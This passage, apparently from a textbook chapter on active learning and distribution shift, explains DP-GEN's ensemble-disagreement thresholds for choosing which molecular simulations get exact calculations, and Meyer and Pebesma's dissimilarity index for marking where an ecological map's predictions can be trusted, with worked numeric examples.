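An uncertainty rule without an upper threshold would give the last arrangement the highest priority. DP-GEN discards it because such a large disagreement often means that the simulation has gone wrong, perhaps by pushing two atoms almost on top of each other. An exact calculation would then waste computer time on an arrangement that never occurs in nature. Discarding it is a crude way to avoid the uninformative labels that misled active learning on questions about pictures. If the arrangement is realistic, a later round can select it once the networks have learned more about similar ones.

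The cycle skips exact calculations for the many arrangements on which the networks already agree. If a round visits 100,000 arrangements and 2% fall between the thresholds, at most 2,000 need exact calculations, and the user can cap the number below that. The cycle ends when almost every arrangement falls below the lower threshold.

As with any ensemble, the four networks can share an error. The program will then accept a wrong force as accurate and skip the calculation that would correct it, unless the user also checks a few arrangements at random.

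The conditions for such a cycle are unusually good. The exact calculation serves as a mentor that can label almost any realistic arrangement with a known amount of computation, and a failed simulation harms nobody. A hospital studying the effects of an untested dose has neither advantage.

### Ecological maps

Ecologists measure a quantity such as soil carbon at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from satellite images and climate records, and use the predictions to map it everywhere. The map has a value for every place, including deserts and mountains unlike any site in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma proposed in 2021 that such maps should show their area of applicability, the region where the model's measured accuracy can be expected to hold.

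Their method first puts all the predictors on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance to the model. For a new place $x$, it finds the distance to the most similar training site $x_i$ and divides it by $\bar{d}$, the average distance between training sites:

$$\mathrm{DI}(x) = \frac{\min_i d(x, x_i)}{\bar{d}}.$$

This is the dissimilarity index. To set a threshold, the method computes the index for each training site, comparing the site only with those outside its cross-validation fold. (Cross-validation splits the data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others.) Values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile are outliers, and the threshold is the largest remaining value. For example, if the 25th percentile is 0.10 and the 75th is 0.22, values above 0.22 + 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.40 are outliers, and the threshold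 is the largest value no greater than 0.40.

If $\bar{d}$ is 4 and the threshold is 0.40, a place at a distance of 1 from its most similar training site has an index of 0.25 and is inside the area. A place at a distance of 3 has an index of 0.75, so it is outside the area and should be blank or shaded on the map.

In simulations, Meyer and Pebesma found that the average error inside the area of applicability was close to the cross-validation error, though the error at any particular place can differ. Outside the area, the cross-validation error no longer applied. Cross-validation also has to match how people will use the map. If the training sites are clustered and the folds are random, each site has a close neighbour in another fold, which makes the threshold strict and the accuracy estimate too high for distant places.

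The importance weights can hide a shift. Suppose every training site is below 500 metres, where altitude has no effect on the vegetation. The model gives altitude no importance, so altitude adds nothing to the distance. A site at 3,000 metres could then count as familiar if its other predictors look ordinary, even though altitude determines what can grow there. Similarly, the CoinRun agent had never learned to represent the coin, so it could not detect that the coin had moved.

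Ecologists can also use the shaded parts of the map to decide where to measure next. A region can be safe to visit even if the map is useless there, so they can collect data without relying on the model's predictions. But the index measures only how unusual a place is. A glacier may have the highest value on the map, yet measuring its soil carbon would teach ecologists little about the farmland that most users care about. If farmland on an unsampled soil type has an index just above the threshold and covers a tenth of the map, a few measurements there would probably be more useful.
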